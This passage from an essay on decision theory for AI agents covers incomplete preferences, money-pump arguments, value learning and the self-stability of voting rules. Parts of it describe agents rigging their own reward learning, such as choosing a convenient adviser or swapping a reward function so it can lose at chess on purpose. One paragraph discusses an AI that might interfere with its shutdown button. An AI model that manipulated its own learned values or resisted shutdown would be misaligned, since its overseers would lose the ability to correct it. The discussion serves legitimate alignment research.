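where E(u, p) is the expected score of p by u. Preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, with continuity slightly strengthened, but not necessarily completeness. If one function is enough, the preferences are complete.

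Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's theorem to this case. They allow each value, and the aggregate too, to have a set of utility functions. The aggregate respects unanimity if and only if every function in its set has the form

u = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ

plus a constant that makes no difference. Each uᵢ comes from the set belonging to value i, and no weight θᵢ is negative. The proof needs a technical condition, which holds whenever a finite list of functions can represent each value's preferences.

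Unanimity therefore still leads to weighted sums, but the agent may have many of them. In the road choice, each value has only one function, so a range of weights determines the aggregate's set. If the range is a single weight, the result is Harsanyi's theorem. If it includes every possible weight, the agent prefers an option only when it is at least as good on both values and better on one.

The values themselves may also be incomplete. Suppose the agent can score people's interests by travelling time or by noise, and can't decide between the two. It can still have complete preferences if it settles on one score and one weight. Danan and colleagues also show that an agent can't always list its acceptable weights separately from its acceptable scores. For example, it might accept a wildlife weight of 3/4 only with the score for time, and a weight of 1/4 only with the score for noise.

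The theorem takes the probabilities as given. If an agent's beliefs may be incomplete too, dropping completeness doesn't automatically leave it with a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that getting such a set requires a stronger assumption that the agent values outcomes the same way whatever state the world is in.

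### Whether some options resist ranking

An agent might leave options unranked because it hasn't thought hard enough about them, but some philosophers think careful thought wouldn't always help. Isaac Levi argues in *Hard Choices* that agents often have to act before they have balanced their values, and that a rational act only has to be "admissible", not optimal.

That leaves open how many options the agent should permit. Suppose it accepts every weight from 0 to 1, and the only possible toll is the earlier one that scores (4, 3). A lenient rule that permits any option not beaten on both values would permit this toll, since neither closing nor opening the road beats it on both. A stricter rule that permits only options that score highest at some accepted weight would exclude it, because no weighted sum would choose it.

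Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par". One of her examples is a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better career, but many people would find the choice just as hard with the higher salary.

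This small-improvement argument leaves open the possibility that the careers can't be compared at all. In a second argument, Chang imagines a skydiving career so dismal that it is clearly worse than accounting, then improves it in small steps, each in a single respect, until it is as good as the original skydiving career. She thinks no such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that the original careers must be comparable.

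In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the same kind of reasoning seems to show that one grain of sand is a heap, since taking away a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one. Chang's argument may work only because "comparable with" is vague. Chang anticipated this worry and argued that the phrase isn't vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

The dispute affects how to represent hard comparisons. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving each item an interval of values can't capture parity, so someone who accepts her view may doubt that a range of weights can capture it either. The dispute matters less for stability, because on any of these views the agent has gaps in its ranking that remain when one option is slightly improved. If the agent were merely ignorant of the right weight, it would have a reason to look for it, and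 the next section covers what happens when it does.

### A loss in two swaps

An agent with gaps in its ranking can end up worse off without ever acting against a preference. Suppose the agent has arranged to charge the toll. A trader offers to close the road instead, and the agent accepts because it doesn't rank the two options. The trader then offers to replace the closure with a different toll that scores (5.5, 4.5). The agent doesn't rank this against closing the road either, so it accepts again. It now has a toll that is worse on both values than the one it gave up.

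Gustafsson grants in *Money-Pump Arguments* that offering these swaps is an unreliable way to exploit an agent. The agent can refuse either swap, and if it stops after the first, the trader has only exchanged two options that the agent hasn't ranked against each other.

The agent can block the trick completely by refusing any swap that lowers its total at even one weight in its range. It will then keep the toll, because switching to closing would lower its total at a weight of 0.4. Under this rule, an agent with no preference between two options keeps the one it already has.

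The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on where it starts. It keeps whichever arrangement is already in place, the toll or the closed road. Someone who dislikes tolls could close the road overnight and rely on the agent to leave it that way.

The agent may also get stuck with a worse option. Suppose it starts with the shabby toll and learns that it can swap this for closing, and then swap closing for the good toll. Making both swaps would be better on both values. But if it considers each swap separately, it vetoes the first and keeps the shabby toll.

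### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth defended the veto rule as a model of real agents. His example is someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. No single utility function over pizzas describes this person, but a committee of two does, if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must approve every swap.

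Each member of a committee of this kind has a utility function, and the committee accepts a swap only if no member's utility falls. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. The options can be plotted so that one is higher than another on every axis exactly when the agent prefers it. The smallest committee that works has one member for each axis this plot needs, which means two members for the road choice.

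He thinks a financial market works this way. Its traders never agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market as a whole has no preference between one distribution of wealth and another. Its later trades depend on which distribution it has reached, but no one can exploit the market. He also suggests that people may be more like committees than like single maximisers.

A commenter worried that this claims too much, since a mind with gaps in its preferences needn't contain anything like separate agents. Wentworth accepted the distinction between behaving like a committee and being built as one, but conjectured that committee-like behaviour would evolve much more easily in a mind that had such parts. His argument covered only choices between outcomes that are known for sure, and he left the extension to risk as an open problem.

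### Why vetoes push an agent towards weights

Suppose the agent's two values, wildlife and people, both score 0, and the agent will receive two offers. The first would add 3 points for wildlife and subtract 1 for people, and the second would add 3 for people and subtract 1 for wildlife.

| What the agent accepts | Wildlife | People |
|---|---|---|
| Neither offer | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 3 | −1 |
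| Only the second | −1 | 3 |
| Both offers | 2 | 2 |

An agent that gives each value a veto refuses both offers and stays at (0, 0). If it foresees the offers, it will see that a successor that accepts both would do better on both values. The agent therefore has a reason to give up its veto rule, and none of its values gives it a reason to keep the rule.

One such successor adds the scores with fixed weights. Any wildlife weight between 1/4 and 3/4 would work, because both offers then raise the total. An agent that started with a range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 would have accepted both offers anyway, but it can have the same problem with closer trade-offs. It would refuse (+4, −3) and (−3, +4) separately, though together they add one point to each value.

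Uncertainty can have the same effect as a sequence of offers. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds an order to charge the toll and which holds an order to close the road. Someone then adds 0.1 to both scores of whichever order is in the left envelope. However the coin landed, the envelopes hold two options that the agent does not rank against each other. But each envelope is equally likely to hold either order, and each order scores slightly higher in the left envelope than it would in the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must therefore prefer the left envelope. An agent that compares expected scores will prefer it, since every function in its set favours it. If the agent instead applied its vetoes separately to each way the coin might have landed, it would have no preference.

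### What the contract argument proves

Nate Soares persuaded John Wentworth that the members of a committee would make deals until the committee acted like a single maximiser. Soares retold their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops the argument and concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to make them more complete.

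In one example, John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John likes anchovy least, so he vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy. David likes anchovy most, so he vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Whether this deal helps both of them depends on how often each kind of offer occurs. In the road example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent starts with the shabby toll and gets an offer to close the road instead. Otherwise, it starts with the road closed and gets an offer of the good toll. The table shows the expected scores of three successors.

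| Successor | Wildlife | People |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes both swaps | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Accepts both swaps | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Accepts closing for the shabby toll, and has a 1/4 chance of accepting the good toll for closing | 9.2 | 1.0 |

Accepting both swaps would be bad for wildlife, because the agent would usually be giving up a closed road. With the 1/4 chance, the road ends up closed 80 per cent of the time, as it would under the vetoes. In the other 20 per cent, the good toll replaces the shabby one, which helps both values.

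Wentworth and Lorell generalise this trick. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A but can't rank some third option C against either. Their model has a finite number of states, and the agent receives random offers to move from its current state to another.

- If the preferences are strongly incomplete, the agent can fill in some missing preferences at random so that C comes up as often as before, while some of the probability of A moves to B.
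- If the preferences aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function already represents them.

The proof of the first claim gives the agent some chance of preferring C to A and some chance of preferring B to C. Raising one chance makes C more common and raising the other makes it less common, so some combination leaves C's frequency unchanged. The proof of the second claim groups together states that the agent doesn't rank against each other. Without strong incompleteness, the groups fall into a single order, and the agent can number them. So only a utility maximiser has no such improvement left to make.

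This "utility maximiser" has a complete ranking of states, but the argument doesn't show how it would rank lotteries, so it doesn't establish that the agent ends up with fixed weights in Harsanyi's sense. The argument also doesn't determine which ranking the agent ends up with. In the road example, the best probability with which to accept the good toll depended on how often the agent expected each offer, so agents that expect different offers may complete their rankings differently.

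Wentworth and Lorell call the argument a sketch and list several weaknesses. The committee members must agree on how likely the offers are. They also look ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer, or evolution, sets their preferences in advance. If they did look ahead while trading, they might accept a worse pizza to exchange later for a better one. The contract would then probably have to specify a policy that could change with time and new information.

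### Choosing between whole plans

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can avoid these losses without filling its gaps. It has to compare whole plans instead of single swaps. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent may follow a plan if no plan still open to it is better, and no such plan was better when it chose earlier. (It also excludes any plan that is exactly as good as one it has already rejected.)

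In the trader case, the agent may keep the toll or swap it for closing. If it swaps, it must then refuse the shabby toll, because it could have kept a better one. When offered (+3, −1) and (−1, +3), it may accept either or both, but it can't refuse both, since accepting both is better on each value than refusing both. Petersen replies that Wentworth and Lorell tacitly assume a way of choosing that lets the agent pass up such gains.

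He proves that his rule protects an agent from every sequence of choices in which it foreseeably accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. This holds if the agent follows whichever plan looks acceptable at each point, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent instead predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, the result holds without that condition.

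Wentworth objected in a comment that this only moves the completion to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favoured that plan. Petersen answered that picking an option doesn't show that the agent prefers it. An agent that picks closing over the toll might next time pick the toll over a slightly improved closure. An observer who inferred from the first choice that the agent considers closing at least as good as the toll would be wrong to predict that it would certainly choose the improved closure. Only a model that keeps the gap in the agent's preferences predicts both choices correctly.

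He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, anyone can tell which it will reach, but it may still be undecided.

New options make things harder, because the agent may reject one in light of others it has already passed up. Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps this can close, but the proof assumes that options divide into classes, with every pair ranked or tied within a class and no pair ranked across classes. An agent with a wildlife score and a people score won't usually meet this condition. For example, a landslide that is terrible for both is worse than closing and worse than the toll, so all three would have to be in the same class, but the agent can't rank closing against the toll. Petersen also proves a result that does apply to such an agent. If the options it now has are all unranked against each other, and no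 possible option is better than any of them, its choice stays open.

This debate began with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that humans can shut down. An AI with no preference about when someone pressed its shutdown button might not spend resources on causing or preventing the press. If such an AI filled in its missing preferences, the proposal could fail. One commenter on Petersen's essay worried that the AI might still interfere with the button whenever that led to a better outcome of the kind it had started with. Petersen agreed that his rule alone doesn't make an AI safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

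### Paying out of caution

Gustafsson thinks that rules like Petersen's fail because they let past options affect present choices. Once the agent has swapped the toll for the closure, it can no longer choose the original toll. It can only keep the closure or take the shabby toll. Gustafsson wrote in an online reply to a similar proposal that the agent should no longer consider what it could have chosen earlier.

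He therefore has to explain why the agent shouldn't make the first swap. He argues that a cautious agent should keep the toll, because swapping can lead, through choices that each seem permissible, to something worse than the toll, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to it. But *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a case in which caution itself makes the agent pay. In the road version of this case, the agent has the toll and will receive up to four offers, which end as soon as it accepts one.

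1. Keep the toll for a small fee.
2. Keep the toll for twice that fee.
3. Close the road for free.
4. Close the road for the small fee.

If the agent reaches the last offer, it may accept or refuse, because it can't rank closing with a fee against the toll. To avoid the risk of paying for a closure, it would accept the free closure at the third offer. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between a toll with a double fee and a free closure. It can't rank these either, so it might pay the double fee. To avoid that risk, it pays the small fee at the start, even though it could have kept the toll for nothing by refusing every offer.

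The agent with vetoes would refuse all four offers. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will follow some rule for choosing between unranked options. He replies that the argument depends only on what it would be rational for the agent to do, not on what the agent expects to do. That reply seems weak when the agent can inspect or write its successor's rule, because the agent has little reason to give something up to guard against a choice it knows the successor won't make.

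Petersen's rule would also save the fee, since it excludes any plan that was worse than keeping the toll. The agent has to remember what it gave up, but it uses the past only to choose between options that it doesn't rank. This is a smaller departure than that of the couple who stuck to their plan to live in Atlanta, because they acted against what they would otherwise have preferred at that point.

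Gustafsson also answers the complaint that nobody could form an opinion about every pair of options. He compares preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum when needed. This makes completeness feasible for an agent that has a method for weighing its values. An agent that finds several equally reasonable methods could still have gaps in its preferences.

### Whether the gaps last

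Suppose an agent with two value systems considers each offer separately and vetoes any that is worse under either system. This agent isn't reflectively consistent if it foresees offers like (+3, −1) and (−1, +3), where each pair gives the change in value under the two systems. A successor with the same rule would reject both offers and stay at (0, 0), but the agent can build a successor that accepts both and reaches (2, 2).

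An agent that compares whole plans can do better, but it has to pick between them carefully. Petersen's rule permits it to accept the first offer, the second, or both. If its successor would pick one of these plans at random, each value has an expected score of 4/3. A successor that was sure to accept both offers would give each value 2, so the agent has reason to build that one instead. The agent can remove this reason by choosing a permissible plan itself and passing it on with the rule. For the road alone, picking at random between closing it and charging the toll does no harm, because no option or lottery beats the random pick on both values.

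With that precaution, an agent with incomplete preferences can be reflectively consistent. It follows a plan that no other available plan beats on every value, so it has no reason to replace a successor that carries out that plan and has the same gaps in its preferences.

Like the resolute couple, though, the agent isn't reflectively stable. It can equally approve of a successor that adds the two scores, since that successor also reaches (2, 2). The agent may have no preference about what happens in situations the plan doesn't cover, so it could lose its gaps the first time it builds a successor, even if none of its values favoured the change.

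The agent could guard against this by changing its present procedure only if the change is better by every function in its set. It would then keep its gaps for the same reason that the agent with vetoes keeps the toll. But this protects the agent only when it edits itself. If it builds a separate system, it has no existing procedure to keep, and it must decide whether to give that system a single set of weights or a range.

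## Changing the weights

An agent that doesn't know how much wildlife should count has a reason to find out. It might study what otters can feel, or ask people whose judgement it trusts, and then change its weights. It may also have a reason to change them without learning anything, because its value systems can include views about how much weight each should have. The earlier argument that an agent will keep any fixed weights doesn't cover these cases, because it was based on the assumption that the weights simply express what the agent wants. These cases also differ from the snow example, where factual predictions changed the weights without changing anyone's view of what matters.

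### What equal weights can mean

Suppose the agent gives wildlife and people equal weight and can commission a study of otters. The study is equally likely to lead the agent to raise the wildlife weight to 0.9 and close the road, or to lower that weight to 0.1 and open the road.

If the weights express what the agent wants, it should refuse the study. Closing is worth 5 and opening 4 by its present weights, so it expects 4.5 with the study. It can get 5.5 by charging the toll without the study.

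Equal weights may instead express uncertainty. The agent may think wildlife has a correct weight, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The table shows what each option would then be worth.

| Correct weight on wildlife | Close the road | Open it | Charge a toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Without the study, the agent still charges the toll. If the study reveals the correct weight, the agent can choose the best option in whichever row is right and expect 8.1 points on average, so the study is worth 2.6 points. A less reliable study is worth less. If the study is right 80 per cent of the time, the agent will move its weight to 0.74 or 0.26 and expect 6.66 points.

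Free evidence cannot lower this expected total, because the agent could always ignore what it learned and charge the toll anyway. But the calculation assumes that totals for different weights are on the same scale, and an agent unsure about ethics may be unable to check this.

An agent that wants equal weights and an agent that is unsure of the weights behave identically until someone offers them the study. They also have different aims when they build successors. The unsure agent wants a successor that will respond to the study as it would, so it approves in advance of weights that differ from its own. It tries to preserve its initial credences about the weights and its rule for updating them.

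Those credences can be wrong in a way that the agent won't correct. As Arbital points out, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule wants its copies to have the same starting beliefs, or those beliefs updated on evidence. The designer who typed 0.45 instead of 0.7 would therefore find it easier to change the weight if the agent regards its weights as estimates and her correction as evidence. But if the agent starts out certain that the right weight is 0.45, or certain that designers know nothing about it, she can't persuade it.

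A commenter on Arbital suggested building systems that defer to human judgement instead of trying to get such settings right at the start. Such an agent would replace its interim settings with the ones people would endorse on reflection. The reply was that the agent might learn a rule that predicts human judgements well during training but fails in unusual cases. For example, it might learn to weigh outcomes by their probability, and later give everything it has to someone who promises an enormous reward but has only a tiny chance of delivering it. If its designers had never thought about such offers, they wouldn't know to look for the problem. The commenter didn't think anyone had yet produced a compelling example of such a problem. Even so, an agent that defers to people still needs a rule for working out what they would endorse, and that rule can be wrong too.

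### Choosing the more convenient adviser

An agent that expects to change its weights may be able to choose how they change. For example, it may know that one adviser always persuades it to set the wildlife weight at 0.9 and that another always persuades it to set the weight at 0.1.

| Whom the agent consults | New weight on wildlife | What it does | Score by the new weights | Score by the present weights |
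|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first adviser | 0.9 | Close the road | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| The second adviser | 0.1 | Open the road | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | Charge the toll | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the agent scores its plans by the weights it will end up with, it will consult the first adviser, because the weights she recommends are the easiest to satisfy. It learns nothing from her, since it already knew what she would say. An agent that scores plans this way is a milder case of the hedonistic agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, which gave itself a utility function that was satisfied whatever happened. If the agent scores its plans by its present weights, the best plan is to consult neither adviser and charge the toll.

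There is a good reason to design an agent that looks ahead to its future values, though. *Value learners and wireheading* explains a proposal by Daniel Dewey for "value learners", which start with a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. The agent has a rule that specifies how likely each function U is to be the right one after any history h of actions and observations. It then chooses the plan with the highest value of

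Σ P(h | plan) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

where the outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner one over utility functions. The essay's example is a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone must judge an action by the utility function it will have after the action.

The drone still can't satisfy itself by overwriting its memory, because it evaluates plans using the rule P(U | h), and damaging a memory chip doesn't change what that rule implies about a given history. But the rule may be too permissive. If it lets an adviser's word determine the drone's values, the drone can choose its values by choosing whom to ask, without tampering with anything.

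*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who comes to want whichever career that parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be one, while being a doctor is worth only 1 to someone who wants that. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. The child would do so even if asking her lowered the value of either career by a point, since 9 is more than 1.

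They then trained simple agents on a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money, which is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, its rule gives the two careers equal probability of being right.

In one version, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The agent could take the money at once, but it learned to walk to the mother first, hear the answer it was certain to get, and walk back to the money. It scored 9.5, while an agent that used its mother's answer as the standard without needing to hear it scored 9.9. The trip was a waste under both reward functions, but the agent made it because its rule didn't treat "banker" as established until the mother had spoken.

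In another version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent learned not to ask. Without hearing their answer, it could assume an even chance that it should want the money, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9. Its score was −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which was the correct one.

### Making the expected weights independent of the agent's actions

The agent in the road example can steer its weights because its expected future weight depends on whom it consults. If w is its present weight on wildlife and w′ is its later one, a condition that blocks this is

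E(w′ | action) = w for every action

The advisers violate this condition, since the expected weight is 0.9 after consulting one and 0.1 after consulting the other. They would satisfy it if each were equally likely to recommend 0.9 or 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues state the condition for reward functions in general, and call a learning process that meets it "unriggable". Bayesian learning meets it, because an agent that could predict which way the evidence would change its estimate should already have changed it.

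The condition removes the agent's incentive to shift its weights in a chosen direction. Suppose the agent will charge the toll whatever its advisers recommend. Scored by its later weights, the toll has an expected value of 6E(w′) + 5(1 − E(w′)). If no action can change E(w′), this is 5.5 whoever the agent consults. The agent can gain from consulting advisers only if it would act differently on different advice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse than some other plan by every reward function it might adopt. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent choose such a plan.

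Even an unriggable process can go wrong, because the agent may be able to change which values it adopts in which circumstances. In one of their examples, an agent will play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. The agent is supposed to want its own side to win, but before the toss it can swap its reward function so that it will want the other side to win. It has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is still unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

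Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger condition, that the learning process be "uninfluenceable". The right reward function must depend only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because their shared answer is then a fact about the family that the child can discover from either of them. If the parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of parent can still determine the career.

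On the grid, the agent facing independent parents learned to ask the father because he was closer. It rated this plan at 5.2, but if the mother's answer was correct, the plan scored 2.45 on average because the agent followed the wrong advice half the time. An agent designed to follow the mother's answer scored 5.0.

Given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after each history as some uninfluenceable process, so an agent would behave the same under either. For the independent parents, though, the equivalent uninfluenceable process needs odd reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. So even if a process is formally uninfluenceable, the agent may not be learning the facts its designers had in mind.

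Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write those instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope if the agent had never been switched on, writing its own won't help, because what it writes isn't evidence of what someone else would have written. The agent managing the road could similarly use the weight that its advisers would have recommended if it had never contacted them.

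This requires designers to specify in advance exactly what counts as an adviser and a recommendation, which is hard. It also conflicts with letting people correct the agent as it runs. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Designers may have to accept that the agent has some opportunity to steer its own learning if they want to be able to fix their mistakes.

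### When values include views about their weights

An agent can also have reason to revise its weights without new evidence. Suppose its wildlife value system includes the view that wildlife should have a weight of 0.8 and people 0.2. Its value system for people includes the view that wildlife should have 0.4 and people 0.6. The agent can average these views, using its present weights to decide how much each view counts:

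w′ = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w)

If the agent starts with equal weights, the average is 0.6. The wildlife view now counts for more, so averaging again gives 0.64, then 0.656. Each round removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 2/3. This is a fixed point, meaning a value that the calculation returns unchanged, because 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 2/3. The agent approaches the same fixed point from any starting weight.

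The revision changes what the agent does. The agent charged the toll when the weight was 0.5, but the weight passes 5/9 in the first round, and above 5/9 the agent closes the road.

If the agent with equal weights cares only about what happens to the road, it should refuse this revision, because closing the road is worth 5 to it and the toll is worth 5.5. It has a reason to accept only if it cares how it sets its weights, or treats its value systems' views as evidence about the right weights. An agent that thinks its weights should be the ones its value systems jointly support can approve of 2/3 but not 0.5.

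The averaging rule favors value systems that assign a lot of weight to themselves. If the people value system had assigned wildlife only 0.2, the fixed point would have been 0.5 and the agent would have charged the toll. If the wildlife system assigned itself all the weight while the people system still gave wildlife 0.4, the weight on wildlife would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.82, and approach 1. The people system would lose all its influence because it gave weight to the wildlife system and received none in return.

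If each value system assigns all the weight to itself, the calculation becomes w′ = w, so every division of the weight is a fixed point. Agents with wildlife weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would be equally ready to endorse their current weights. If each system instead assigned all the weight to the other, a weight of 0.9 would become 0.1 and then 0.9 again, and only equal weights would stay the same.

An agent with three or more value systems could make it harder for a system to gain weight by favoring itself if it used each system only to divide weight among the others. This doesn't work with two systems, because each has only one other system to give weight to. The agent would then need another way to decide how much each system's evaluation of itself should count, and the two systems may conflict on that as well.

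### Voting rules that survive their own vote

An agent that settles conflicts by voting, as in the moral parliament, can ask whether its delegates would vote to keep the voting rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study this question for a group that votes on whether to replace the status quo. A change passes if at least s voters support it. Barbera and Jackson call the threshold s self-stable if no other threshold would get s or more votes to replace it.

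Suppose two of five delegates most want a threshold of three, and the other three most want four. Each delegate likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the current threshold is three, the three delegates who prefer four have enough votes to adopt it. If it is already four, at most two delegates would support any replacement, so it stays in place. All five would vote to lower a threshold of five or to raise a threshold of one or two. Four is therefore the only self-stable threshold.

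In Barbera and Jackson's model, voters choose the threshold before they know what the group will vote on, when each knows only how likely she is to support a change. Once they know their positions on a proposal, they can't alter the result by changing the threshold. If the proposal has enough support to pass, its supporters can block any higher threshold that would stop it. If it doesn't, they don't have enough votes to lower the threshold either.

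If all the voters are equally likely to support a change, they all prefer simple majority rule to a higher threshold. This is true even in a cautious group where each voter has only a 1 per cent chance of supporting the change. However the votes divide, a voter would probably be on the larger side, since she is no different from anyone else, so she wants the larger side to win.

The result changes when some voters are more likely than others to want change. Barbera and Jackson describe ten voters, of whom six have a 99 per cent chance of supporting a change and four have a 1 per cent chance. The six voters' favourite threshold is four, because if four people support a change, each of the six is probably one of them. The other four's favourite is eight. Simple majority rule, with a threshold of six, isn't self-stable, because the six can lower the threshold to four. The other four can then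 raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another example, three voters each have a 1/2 chance of supporting a change, a fourth has a 3/8 chance and a fifth has a 3/16 chance. The first three prefer a threshold of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. Under a threshold of three, the first three voters can lower it to two. Under a threshold of two, the other two can raise it to three. Barbera and Jackson prove that a group always has a self-stable threshold if it has only two kinds of voter and everyone of the same kind is equally likely to support change. A parliament with delegates only for wildlife and people would therefore have at least one self-stable threshold if delegates for the same value were equally likely to support change, but adding delegates for another value could leave it with none.

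A separate threshold for changing the rule can solve the problem. If the five voters use simple majority rule for ordinary decisions but require four votes to amend it, the three who want a lower threshold don't have enough votes to change it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has some stable pair of thresholds. But which pairs are stable depends on the group, and even the common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments can be unstable.

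California had the reverse arrangement until 2000. Certain school bonds and taxes needed a two-thirds majority, but voters could change that requirement with a simple majority. A proposal to lower the requirement to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, too little to pass one of the bonds under either requirement.

Making amendments harder protects bad rules as well as good ones. If any change requires unanimity, a single delegate can preserve a threshold that all the others dislike. Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which constitutions last, not which are best. An agent that gives its parliament a strict amendment rule makes its procedure more durable, but still needs a separate reason to think the procedure is worth keeping.

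### Rules that choose themselves

Barbera and Jackson give the existing rule an advantage, since it stays in place unless enough voters support a replacement. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, sets a harder test. A group chooses a rule from a list, and the voters rank the rules by the options they would select. A rule passes if it selects itself when the group uses it to make this choice.

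Suppose a parliament of five delegates uses the Borda count to choose a policy for the road. Three speak for wildlife and rank closing first, the toll second and opening last. Two speak for a village that wants light traffic and rank the toll first, opening second and closing last. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0, so the toll wins with 7 points, ahead of closing with 6 and opening with 2. Another rule, which counts only first places, would select closing. If the delegates now use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, the three for wildlife will prefer the first-place rule because it would close the road. With only two options, the Borda count follows the majority, so it selects the first-place rule over itself.

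Koray calls a rule universally self-selective if it passes this test for every set of rankings and every finite list of rivals that includes it. With at least three options, he proves that if a rule treats all options alike and selects any option that everyone ranks first, it is universally self-selective only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship passes because the dictator's favourite rule is the one that gives her what she most wants. A rule that always selected one particular voter's least favourite option would also pass, since she would rank it last. (That rule isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it can reject an option that everyone wants.)

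Koray and Slinko (2006) argue in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* that this test is too strong, because a rule has to select itself even from a list that includes rules no society would consider using. They show that some rules other than dictatorship can pass if the list includes only rules that always select Pareto-optimal options.

The list can also make the test too easy. Koray and Slinko give an example with 19 voters in which four common voting rules each select a different one of four options. If these rules are the only candidates, the voters rank them in the same pattern as the options, so each rule selects itself.

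An agent that adds scores with fixed weights is not subject to Koray's theorem, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings. No rival rule can select an option with a higher weighted sum than the agent's own rule does, so the agent's rule always selects itself or ties. This holds even when several values have positive weight. In the case of the five delegates, such an agent would compare the weighted totals for the toll and for closing, whether it was choosing between policies or between rules. The theorem is a problem for an agent that has only rankings, or that won't compare scores across values. That agent can avoid the problem by limiting the rival rules or favouring the existing one, but it has to decide how to do so.

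### Uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty

The agent can doubt any method for revising its weights. It may be unsure how much wildlife matters, and also unsure how to act given that uncertainty. If it adopts another rule to settle that second doubt, it can doubt that rule too. This seems to start an infinite regress that would prevent it from ever deciding anything.

Sometimes the doubts shrink as the agent works through them. Suppose it splits its credence equally between a theory on which only wildlife matters and one on which only people matter. It has to choose between closing the road, which scores 10 or 0 depending on the theory, and a modest toll, which scores 5 or 3. One rule scores each option by its average, which favours closing the road. A more cautious rule scores each option halfway between its average and its worst case, which favours the toll. The agent gives each rule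 half its credence. It can then apply both rules again to its uncertainty about which rule's scores are right.

| Round | Closing, average rule | Closing, cautious rule | Toll, average rule | Toll, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.13 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 3.66 |

By the third round, the toll has the best score under both rules. Each round cuts the difference between the two rules' scores for an option to a quarter, so the score for closing approaches 3.33 and the score for the toll approaches 3.67. The agent never has to be certain which rule is correct.

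The agent may still need more than repetition to reach an answer. If the toll scored 4 or 3, as an earlier one did, both options' scores would approach 3.33. In every round, the average rule would favour closing and the cautious rule would favour the toll. The agent could discover that the options are equally good only by working out the limit.

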